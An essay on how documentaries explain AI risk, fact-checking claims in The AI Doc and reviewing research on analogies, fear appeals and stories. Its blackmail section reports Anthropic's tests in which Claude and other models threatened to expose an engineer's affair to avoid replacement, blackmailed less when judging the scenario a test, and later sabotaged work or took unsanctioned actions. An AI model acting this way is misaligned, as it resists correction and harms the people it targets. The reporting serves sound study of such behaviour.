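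A few early viewers were still confused. One couldn't tell how Sable had stopped its competitors, or why the virus it released stopped at 10%. The same viewer thought the video didn't make clear why Sable did the things that led to extinction. Another praised the film but suspected it was too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it. If the makers of a story can't explain an event in it, there is probably a premise they haven't explained either.

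### Explaining a harm that already exists

Present harms are easier to explain because people can observe every step. In *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch shows how AI companies depend on people who label data and moderate content. ICS Film's *Sundance 2026 review* (2026) describes the core of the film as this hidden and mostly underpaid labour, which companies draw largely from poorer countries by promising steady work.

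AI companies need people to train, moderate and maintain their systems. They hire workers in places where wages are low, and users of the finished product never see these workers. Some of the work is distressing, as it was for the Kenyan workers Karen Hao met.

This nearly meets the standard for an adequate explanation. It covers part of how engineers make AI and traces each step to the harm without guessing about future technology. Workers can describe what happened to them, and a film-maker could check their accounts against contracts and payslips. But interviews can't show how common bad conditions are, so a film-maker would need wider evidence on pay and health before blaming the whole industry.

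Speakers who warn about loss of control can't match this, because the event hasn't happened. They can still use the same method of explaining one step at a time, and say clearly when they move from what researchers have observed to what they expect.

### Do analogies, animation and stories help people understand?

People often overestimate how well they understand science. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, an international survey, more than 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could then pick the correct definition and explanation from the options.

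Analogies can make this worse. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley had 61 students read 37 short statements about geology. Half the students saw versions with a brief analogy, such as one comparing magma rising through rock to oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing. All the students rated how likely they were to understand a short text on each subject. The average rating was 3.45 out of 5 with analogies and 2.96 without, and none of the 37 statements scored lower with its analogy.

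In a second experiment, 54 students read the same statements within longer texts of about 1,000 words and then took a test. The analogies made no overall difference to confidence or test scores. Both groups overestimated their scores, by an average of 1.19 questions out of five. A longer explanation may therefore stop an analogy from inflating confidence, but it didn't make these analogies useful.

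How a speaker presents an analogy probably matters. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of 874 analogies in geoscience teaching materials, 81% of which didn't explain how the familiar thing matched the unfamiliar one. The ant line doesn't explain this either. Wiley, Griffin and colleagues reported in *Reading analogies can lead to illusions of understanding in Geoscience* that elaborating with images improved both students' understanding and their judgement of how well they understood.

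Raimi and colleagues tested analogies for climate change, a subject closer to AI risk because it also involves uncertain future harm. They randomly assigned American adults to read a plain account of climate change or one that compared it to a disease, a disaster or a court case. Among the 353 people they analysed, readers of each analogy found their passage more helpful than readers of the plain account did, but they didn't know more facts about climate change.

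The disease analogy made conservatives more likely to agree that climate change would get worse without action and that its effects could be unprecedented. When Raimi and colleagues repeated the test with 190 people, almost all of that effect disappeared, and the analogy didn't change which policies people supported. The combined effects on readers' beliefs were small. Test audiences will probably tell a film-maker that a comparison was helpful whether or not they learned anything from it.

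A video can leave viewers as confident in a wrong explanation as in a correct one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers to watch one of two videos about force. The videos were similar in length and clarity, but one taught the common mistaken idea that a moving object stores force. On a test scored from 0 to 1, viewers of that video averaged 0.65 for mistaken ideas and 0.50 for correct ones, while viewers of the correct video averaged 0.35 and 0.63. The two groups were about equally confident that they had watched a good explanation and understood it.

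Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite earlier research in which animations contributed to an illusion of understanding, for example by drawing attention to details that didn't matter, though they didn't compare animation with text themselves. *The AI Doc* uses a lot of handmade animation, which may well keep viewers watching, but a drawing of a neural network won't help them understand it unless it shows what training changes.

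The evidence for stories is better. In *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) combined experiments with more than 33,000 participants in over 75 samples and found that people understood and remembered stories more easily than essays. Readers also tend to judge their own understanding more accurately for stories than for explanatory texts, according to a review of research in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*. So the 80,000 Hours team had good reason to begin with a story. But someone who remembers every event in "AI 2027" may still not be able to explain why any of it is likely.

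None of these experiments tested explanations of AI risk, and most of them used students or written texts, but they do suggest an easy check for film-makers. Griffin and colleagues describe 12 studies in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. A director can show a rough cut to a few people who know nothing about AI and ask them to explain why engineers couldn't just give the AI good goals, instead of asking whether the film was clear. If they answer with an analogy about ants instead of an explanation, the film needs another scene that explains the reason.

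## Checking the claims that speakers make

Viewers can be as confident in a clear but false explanation as in a true one, as the experiment with the physics videos found. A film-maker therefore has to check what speakers say as well as whether audiences can follow it. The procedure is simple, though it can take hours for a single sentence:

1. Write down the exact words, who said them and when.
2. Find the primary source, such as the researchers' own report, the text of the law or the original measurement.
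3. Separate what someone found from the words that other people have used to describe it.
4. Look for corrections, replies and later research.
5. Decide whether the missing context would change what a reasonable viewer concludes.

Rebuttals need the same treatment. In her review for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt picks out three claims in *The AI Doc* as misleading or plainly false. She is partly right about all three, but each of her rebuttals also has a flaw. (Claims that were true when a speaker made them and later became outdated are a separate problem.)

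### Did an AI model learn blackmail "on its own"?

Roher discusses a test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed someone, and asks, "And nobody taught it to do that?" Jeffrey Ladish replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own."

Anthropic first described the test in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on abilities and risks that a company publishes with a new model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage. Researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

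A larger study followed in June 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real uses usually offer better alternatives. These percentages come from one artificial scenario, so viewers can't use them to judge how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use.

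*Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post by the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, explaining that his team went through hundreds of prompts to develop the scenario. They made the chief executive unreachable, had employees try and fail to persuade the chief technology officer, and gave the replacement an imminent deadline. Each detail made harmful action look more like the only option. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

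Weiss-Blatt is right that Ladish's answer obscures all this. A viewer who hears "on its own" will probably imagine an AI that was doing office work and suddenly turned to crime.

She goes too far in saying that others have "debunked" the blackmail story. The researchers built a situation that invited blackmail, but they didn't tell the model to commit it, and an artificial test can still show how a model behaves in the situation being tested. Lynch also reported that prompts his team had tuned for one Claude model worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

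Anthropic later investigated the behaviour, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that its main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools or act on its own. They think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters in such stories often do.

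They tested this by training a model on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This supports their explanation and suggests that human writers had accidentally taught the model to blackmail. It also makes the similar results across companies less surprising, because their models all learn from much the same writing.

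One of Lynch's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that Claude was acting out a story. When researchers asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real, it committed blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test. A model that was playing a part would have no obvious reason to blackmail less often when it suspected a test. But a model's statements about its beliefs may not be reliable.

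Anthropic has since fixed the original problem, at least as this test measures it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets full marks, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in less familiar situations. Newer models also misbehaved in tests in 2026. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that some sabotaged work and helped with fraud in simulations. *Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with internet access on and some safety filters off.

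Ladish was right that nobody set out to teach Claude blackmail and that the behavior is worrying. Roher could have made the answer accurate by also asking what the researchers did to get that result.

### Is selling a sandwich more regulated than developing AI?

Connor Leahy tells Roher, "There is currently more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on AI development. Weiss-Blatt notes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Senator Bernie Sanders have used the same comparison. Checking it requires a definition of "more regulation," which could mean the number of rules, the cost of obeying them, or whether a business needs permission before it sells anything.

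Leahy's comparison between AI and sandwich shops holds up best as a claim about needing permission. American state and local authorities regulate sandwich shops, mostly by adapting a model code written by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An owner normally needs a permit, and inspectors can close a dangerous kitchen. When *The AI Doc* opened in March 2026, no American law required a company to get a licence before training or releasing a general-purpose AI model.

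AI developers did have some rules by then. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Both laws are much newer than food law, and neither requires regulators to inspect a model before its release, as they would inspect a restaurant kitchen before it opens.

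Weiss-Blatt calls the sandwich claim false. She quotes Lina Khan, who wrote for the Federal Trade Commission that "AI is covered by existing laws", and lists competition, consumer protection, employment, privacy and several other areas of law. But most of these laws deal with how companies sell and use AI, while Leahy was talking about developing it. A sandwich shop must also obey competition, consumer and employment law, in addition to food law. Her list shows that AI companies are subject to existing laws, which is worth telling viewers, but it can't show that they face more regulation than a sandwich shop.

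A Pennsylvania case supports Khan's general point. The state is suing over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed professional. *No AI Law, No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the state is relying on its existing Medical Practice Act. No court has settled the case.

Tejas Athni, reporting for a medical publisher, warns that licensing and consumer law may not be enough to deal with chatbots that behave like doctors but disclaim a doctor's responsibilities. The FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI model, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. This is partly because the law exempts some software from medical device rules, and partly because companies work hard to keep their products from being classed as devices.

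Leahy's comparison is a reasonable complaint that America doesn't require AI companies to get permission in advance. It is misleading if viewers take it to mean that an AI company can do whatever it likes, and Roher gave them no way to tell which Leahy meant.

### The water figure in "Empire of AI"

Karen Hao makes the film's claim about drinking water, and Weiss-Blatt's reply depends partly on a mistake in Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

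Andy Masley noticed the problem. He runs an organisation in Washington for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and Undark (2025) reports that he had spent months questioning common claims about AI and water. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), he divided Hao's figure for Cerrillos by the population there and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, much less than an adult needs to drink.

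Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave the area's water use in litres when the numbers were really in cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres. The corrected calculation is:

- Google told the authorities that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year.
- Residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, where the book had 5.10 million.
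- The data centre could therefore use 1.045 times as much water as the residents, or slightly more than all of them together.

Hao thanked Masley, wrote "I take full responsibility" and accepted that a sense-check would have caught the error. She sent her publisher a new sentence saying that the data centre could use more water than the entire population.

Hao also corrected a forecast about AI's water use worldwide. The book said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had forecast that AI would *withdraw* this much, meaning companies would take it from rivers and other sources, whether or not they returned it. Their forecast for consumption, the water that evaporates, was only about a tenth as large. Hao changed "consume" to "use".

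Masley puts the Cerrillos error at a factor of 4,500. The mistaken unit accounts for a factor of 1,000. The rest comes from his estimate that the data centre would use only about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit did. Hao declined to apply such a discount. She argued that researchers don't agree on which one to use for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase.

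Both have a point, since residents deciding whether to allow a data centre need to know its limit as well as its likely use. But Hao has acknowledged an error by a factor of 1,000, and the figure of 4,500 also relies on Masley's estimate.

Masley also compares the data centre with the whole local water system, which serves about 650,000 people, and calculates that the centre would raise demand by 3%. The increase would be nearer 2.6%, because he gives a million gallons a day as 1.77 billion litres a year when it is about 1.4 billion. At its permitted maximum, the data centre would take about 10% of what the system supplied in 2019. A resident who would accept a 2.6% increase might still object to 10%, especially in a drought.

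In December 2025, after Hao published her corrections, Masley added a note praising her for being direct and fixing the two main errors.

### Could data centres leave people without drinking water?

In the film Hao says, "People are literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water." The word "literally" makes this sound as if it is happening, while "potentially" makes it only a possibility. Hao also doesn't say in this sentence where these people live, so viewers can't look up their water supply.

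Data centres do not threaten the water supply of the United States as a whole. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that they used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the country's consumption, mostly for internet services other than AI. Their use has probably grown since, given how many data centres companies are building, but from a very low share.

People drink from a local supply, so a national total isn't enough to judge a data center's effect on water. One large building can strain a small town's wells without visibly changing the national figure. When Google applied to build a data center in Cerrillos in 2019, Chile was already nine years into a severe drought.

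Weiss-Blatt calls Hao's statement "highly misleading" and gives three reasons. The first is that Hao "had to issue corrections" because a key figure was off by a factor of 4,500. That factor is Masley's, and Hao's correction was for a factor of 1,000. An error about one proposed building in a book is a good reason to ask Hao for her evidence, but it doesn't prove that a different statement in a film is false.

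Her second reason is better. In drought-prone Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion. She puts the data centres' share of the county's water at 0.1%. A viewer who has seen only pictures of huge server halls would learn a lot from that comparison. But it covers a single county with millions of residents, so it can't rule out trouble in a smaller place or another country.

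Weiss-Blatt also writes that most of the water data centres use "returns to its source unchanged". Masley's article suggests that this idea comes from counting the water used by power stations that supply data centres with electricity, as the study Hao cited does. Power stations return most of the water they take, but many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which is lost as vapour. Closed-loop cooling, which Weiss-Blatt mentions, reuses water and needs much less, but not every data centre has it.

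Neither Hao nor Weiss-Blatt offers evidence of a town that has lost its drinking water to a data centre, and Masley says that data centres don't seem to have harmed access to water anywhere in America. Hao's warning could be right for a dry place with a small supply, but she would need to name one. The question also matters outside the film because communities across America are seeking moratoria on data centres, as the introduction to the podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) notes. Residents deciding whether to support a moratorium need to know what share of their own supply a data centre could take in a dry year.

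### How "60 Minutes" reported that an AI had taught itself Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a long report on Google. Its introduction, as printed in Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, describes "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". As an example, the correspondent, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had "adapted on its own" after someone asked it questions in Bengali, a language he claimed it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice-president, added that "it can now translate all of Bengali".

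Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, looked up Google's paper on the program, PaLM. The paper showed that Google had already trained PaLM on Bengali, which made up 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. Mitchell argued that a model can't produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so 0.026% is about 200 million tokens, enough to fill hundreds of books. Fox News gave the share as 0.006%, so a careful editor would check Google's paper. Even the lower figure contradicts what Pelley told viewers.

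*60 Minutes* said that Google's PaLM model had not been trained to know Bengali. A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed that PaLM had no training in Bengali. Google had trained it to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made this narrower claim at a conference in 2022, when he said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English."

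Even the narrower claim needed checking. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a May 2023 study by Google researchers Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster, found that PaLM's training data accidentally included more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering at least 44 languages. PaLM may therefore have had many more examples to learn from than Pichai realised.

CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News, but it told The Daily Beast that the clip was about PaLM, the technology underlying Google's chatbot Bard, rather than Bard itself. This clarification was useful but did not address the false statement about training.

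The story also shows why the exact words and speaker matter. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* attributes the sentence about the untaught language to Pichai, but according to BuzzFeed News, Pelley said it. A chief executive misdescribing his own product on television is quite different from a reporter misunderstanding it, and anyone who relied on the Business Standard article would wrongly accuse Pichai.

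### What the errors have in common

In each case a few missing words made the claim more dramatic, and a speaker could have included them in about the same time:

| Claim | What was missing or wrong | A version the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned blackmail "on its own" | How researchers designed the test | In a test that left it few other options, Claude usually chose blackmail, although nobody told it to |
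| Selling a sandwich is more regulated than AI development | The kind of regulation, and the country | American sandwich shops usually need a permit before they open, but AI companies didn't need one to release a model when the film came out |
| People risk running out of drinking water | The place and the size of its supply | At its permitted maximum, a data centre proposed in Cerrillos could take about a tenth of the local system's water |
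| The Cerrillos data centre could use over 1,000 times as much water as residents | The right unit | It could use slightly more water than all the residents |
| A Google model picked up Bengali untaught | The word "translate" | The model could translate Bengali, although Google hadn't specifically trained it to |

Errors like these last because people repeat striking claims without checking the source. Weiss-Blatt says that the blackmail story is one of the most repeated "facts" in reviews of the film. Hao's book had almost 1,000 reviews on Amazon by the time Masley wrote about the water figure, and he believes he was the first to notice the mistake. Critics also repeat claims without checking them, as Weiss-Blatt did with Masley's figure of 4,500. People also check claims they dislike more carefully than claims they agree with, so it helps to have an opponent read a script.

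Muldowney and Bender list two more statements that Roher did not challenge. One speaker says AI can generate images and video "from scratch". This leaves out the huge collections of existing images and video that developers use to train such systems. Muldowney and Bender say most of that material was "stolen", which is a disputed legal claim. Another speaker says AI can find "the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it". No experiment could show that, so the right response is to ask which patterns AI has found so far.

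### Who checks a claim before the public hears it

Magazines with a tradition of fact-checking do the most to verify what speakers claim. *The New Yorker* has a department whose checkers go through a writer's documents and contact the people in the story, including those who refused an interview. Because the checkers didn't write the article, they have less reason to keep a good line that might be wrong. Many other magazines and most newspapers leave much of this work to reporters and editors.

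Books usually get less checking than readers assume. American publishers often have a lawyer look for passages that could lead to a lawsuit, but they rarely verify the facts in non-fiction. Authors promise in their contracts that the work is accurate, and those who want a fact-checker normally hire one themselves. Endnotes can help readers find errors, though. Hao's included the calculation behind her Cerrillos figure, which allowed Masley to see what had gone wrong.

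Documentary makers have no standard procedure for checking facts. Distributors generally require insurance against legal claims such as defamation, invasion of privacy and use of footage without permission, so a lawyer reviews the film for those risks. A speaker who says something false about AI in general probably hasn't defamed anyone. The lawyer may therefore question an unkind remark about an executive but have no reason to object to the sandwich line.

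Muldowney and Bender accuse Roher of not doing journalism and mock the lack of fact-checking. Viewers can't tell whether anyone on his team checked the three claims, only that he didn't challenge them. A film-maker could give each factual claim in the final cut to a researcher who wasn't involved in the interviews, then publish the sources on the film's website. For a 104-minute film, this would cost little compared with three years of production. Broadcasters have editorial rules and more staff, but the *60 Minutes* case shows that these aren't enough when nobody reads the company's own paper.

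Reporters who cover AI can also use published guidance. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw on more than 50 articles from major publications to warn against loose comparisons with human intelligence, uncritical use of company statements, and burying a system's limitations. Following this advice would have improved Pelley's report for CBS. In August 2023, four months after the broadcast, the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its *Stylebook*, advising reporters to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics.

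Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against describing AI as acting independently of people. That advice needs adjusting now that companies sell AI agents that work for hours without supervision. The agents in the British tests created fake identities and tried to deceive a stranger, and a reporter who left this out would mislead readers. A better report describes what the agent did, and then what people had told it, what they had allowed it to do and what they had switched off.

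Emily Bender responded to the Bengali report by asking what "all of Bengali" means and how Google had tested it. These are two of the most useful questions an interviewer can ask, and neither requires technical knowledge. If a speaker can't answer, the film-maker can cut the claim or tell viewers that it has no evidence behind it.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) is a good example of how to report an artificial test. It describes a simulation in which Claude helped an employee leak evidence of a safety problem. The headline is alarming, but readers learn from the line beneath it that this happened in testing, and from the summary at the top that researchers deliberately construct such scenarios. The reporter, Effie Webb, quotes Claude's instructions, which included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". She also read the transcripts and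 found that the boss Claude disobeyed was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, a detail missing from Anthropic's 14,000-word post.

Webb then quotes Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, as saying that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome and that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI sound dangerous. She also lets Lynch, who led the research, explain why he still finds the result worrying. Her main omission is how often Claude behaved this way when researchers repeated the simulation. One more sentence could have told readers whether the behavior was common or rare.

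## Using fear and personal story

A film can contain only true statements and still mislead viewers about how likely a disaster is. A frightened narrator or a picture of a baby can suggest a probability that nobody has stated. Fear is a reasonable response to a serious danger, and a film that made the danger seem dull would also mislead people. Frightening viewers becomes sensationalism when it causes more alarm than the evidence supports.

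### When fear fits the evidence

A useful test is whether a scene would still be fair if the viewer knew how probable the event is and who disputes it. Nick Holt's interview with Megan Garcia passes this test as an account of her son's suicide, because it describes something that happened and doesn't depend on a forecast. It would mislead only if viewers took it as a measure of how often chatbots contribute to suicide. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose suicide led many people to search for news about AI. A film-maker can address this problem by giving whatever figures exist, or by saying that nobody has reliable ones.

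Forecasts are harder to present fairly. In *The AI Doc*, Tristan Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school." Brian Tallerico opens *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* with this line and takes it to mean that these people fear for their children's existence within the next decade. American children start high school at about 14, so without knowing the children's ages, viewers can't tell whether the forecast covers a few years or more than ten.

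The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, with no deadline. An event can't be more likely to happen before a deadline than to happen at all, so the typical respondent's figure for the years before high school would be 5% or less. A worried audience would be a worse guide. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate at the Harvard event rose from 50% to 70% in a single session.

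Many people dispute the forecast, for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records the complaint that talk of future danger distracts from present harms and the argument that fiction and culture have taught the public to fear AI, but neither shows that the risk is small.

With this information, a 5% chance of such an outcome would still frighten most parents, but viewers would no longer take Harris's line for the usual view among researchers. Harris could have made the line fair by adding, "Most AI researchers think that's unlikely, but few of them rule it out."

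### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message meant to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. It usually describes how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect the audience, and often recommends a remedy. A leaflet about tetanus, for example, might describe the disease, warn that a dirty wound can cause it and recommend a vaccine. Researchers distinguish people's belief that the remedy works (response efficacy) from their belief that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

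*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, which predicts that people who see a serious threat and a remedy they can use tend to deal with the danger, for example by planning to get vaccinated. People who see the threat but no usable remedy may instead deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message.

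*Appeal to fear in health care* reports that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified similar reactions in 1953. Some people avoided thinking about the topic, some turned against the person warning them, and others forgot the message or minimised the threat.

Films about extinction can easily leave viewers without a remedy, because making AI safe, unlike getting a vaccine, isn't something one person can do alone. Viewers of *The AI Doc* hear Amodei say that no one can stop the train, and later hear that they should call their representatives and press for an international treaty. Zvi was disappointed that Roher didn't say more about whether countries such as China could agree to one. He also reports that the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the ending by saying that the national security establishment will keep making the final decisions. Viewers who agree with Cowen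 will think the film's remedy won't work.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Meta-analyses of fear appeals usually report an effect size called *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means that the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the people who saw a milder one or none. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, list several results that show how much the remedy and the choice of outcome matter:

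- In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, strong fear appeals that included a statement about the remedy had an effect of 0.43, based on 92 comparisons.
- Peters and colleagues (2013) looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11, which was not statistically significant. When people had an effective remedy that they could carry out, the effect was 0.31. These figures come from only eight and six comparisons.
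- Sheeran and colleagues (2014) studied attempts to make people take a risk more seriously, including some that weren't fear appeals. Those that also convinced people that the remedy worked had an additional effect of 0.38. Those that convinced people both that it worked and that they could do it had an additional effect of 0.98, but only seven comparisons support that figure.

Bigsby and Albarracín combined 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, to find out which information about a remedy makes fear appeals more effective. The appeals changed intentions and behaviour more when they included evidence that the remedy works. Telling people that they were able to carry it out made no measurable difference. If this applies to AI, a film would do better to show a case in which phone calls to politicians changed a law than to show how easy it is to call.

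The evidence that fear backfires without a remedy is weaker than the evidence that a remedy helps. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear combined with a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals made people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour worse on average. Bigsby and Albarracín also found no measurable difference when a message cast doubt on its own remedy. A film that offers no remedy will probably persuade fewer people and may make some avoid the subject, but the research doesn't suggest that the audience as a whole will do the opposite of what the film-maker wants.

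These results are a seriously limited guide to films about AI. Many of the studies dealt with health, where people can protect themselves. People in an experiment have also agreed to take part, whereas a frightened viewer at home can stop watching.

Few studies follow people long enough to see what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one of them measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw a version without the fear appeal.

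A larger problem for anyone who wants to inform the public is that these studies measure success by how persuasive a message is, so one that exaggerated a threat could score very well.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that tested the effect of fear in messages about extinction itself. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope, much as *The AI Doc* does.

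The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one, and increased the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%. Its readers were a third as likely as people who had read nothing to call the risk extremely low. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. But readers found it less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect on their estimates.

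All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article had the highest average, though the differences between articles were too small to rule out chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's strength partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, which fits the finding about remedies for other dangers.

Johanna acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. She also used only one article for each emotion, so something else about an article could explain its effect. Still, the results give a film-maker no reason to think that viewers must be terrified before they will support regulation.

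### Why people get absorbed in stories

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) cites research in which stories made imagined events resemble direct experience and made people less inclined to argue with the message. Stories are therefore a good way to introduce an unfamiliar danger, but people who aren't arguing with a message are also less likely to notice a missing step in its reasoning.

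Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether people would take a distant risk more seriously if they imagined it happening in their own lives. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story about themselves while an AI system suggested the next few words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants, chosen at random, read an expert's story on the same subject or used the tool to write about something unrelated.

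Writing about themselves made people feel closer to the risk than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for medical training and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy views, again compared with the expert's story, varied much more by topic. It was 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and people who already knew about science funding hardly changed their views.

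The sense of closeness seemed to explain much more of the change than absorption did, and the researchers found no separate effect through absorption once they had accounted for closeness. This suggests that a gripping story may change few minds unless viewers can see what it has to do with them. The evidence is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel close to a risk, and neither subject was AI risk.

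Describing a single victim can also make a risk easier to imagine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a project led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one danger from AI, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a victim, and the other gave statistics. Both versions raised concern, but stories about a victim raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

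The most compelling story was about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It described a hypothetical future, while the other stories came from news reports. A film-maker therefore can't judge whether a story is fair by how much it concerns readers. The same article warns that a story can be too vivid, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have been too vivid about nuclear power. A film with an invented victim needs to say on screen that the victim is invented, and its narrator needs to say how likely the event is.

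### Roher as an expectant father

Roher builds *The AI Doc* around his wife's pregnancy, which gives viewers someone to care about. A newcomer may not know what to ask about neural networks but can understand a father who wants to know whether his son will be all right. The pregnancy also helps explain why Roher keeps asking until he gets an answer in plain words.

Viewers also have reason to believe Roher is sincere. Zvi thinks many of the film's editing choices clearly come from an outsider trying to cope with anxiety, and that they work because they make the film seem genuine. Tallerico, a father of three, calls Roher's curiosity heartfelt. But a sincere narrator can still be wrong, and showing a baby makes the audience care more about a disaster without making the disaster more likely.

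Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. According to Zvi, many of those who fear extinction say no, and Yudkowsky says he won't have one in this timeline. Nearly all the optimists say there has never been a better time. Amodei advises people to do what they would have done anyway. This is more guarded than the message TheWrap's critic attributes to the chief executives, that everything will be great.

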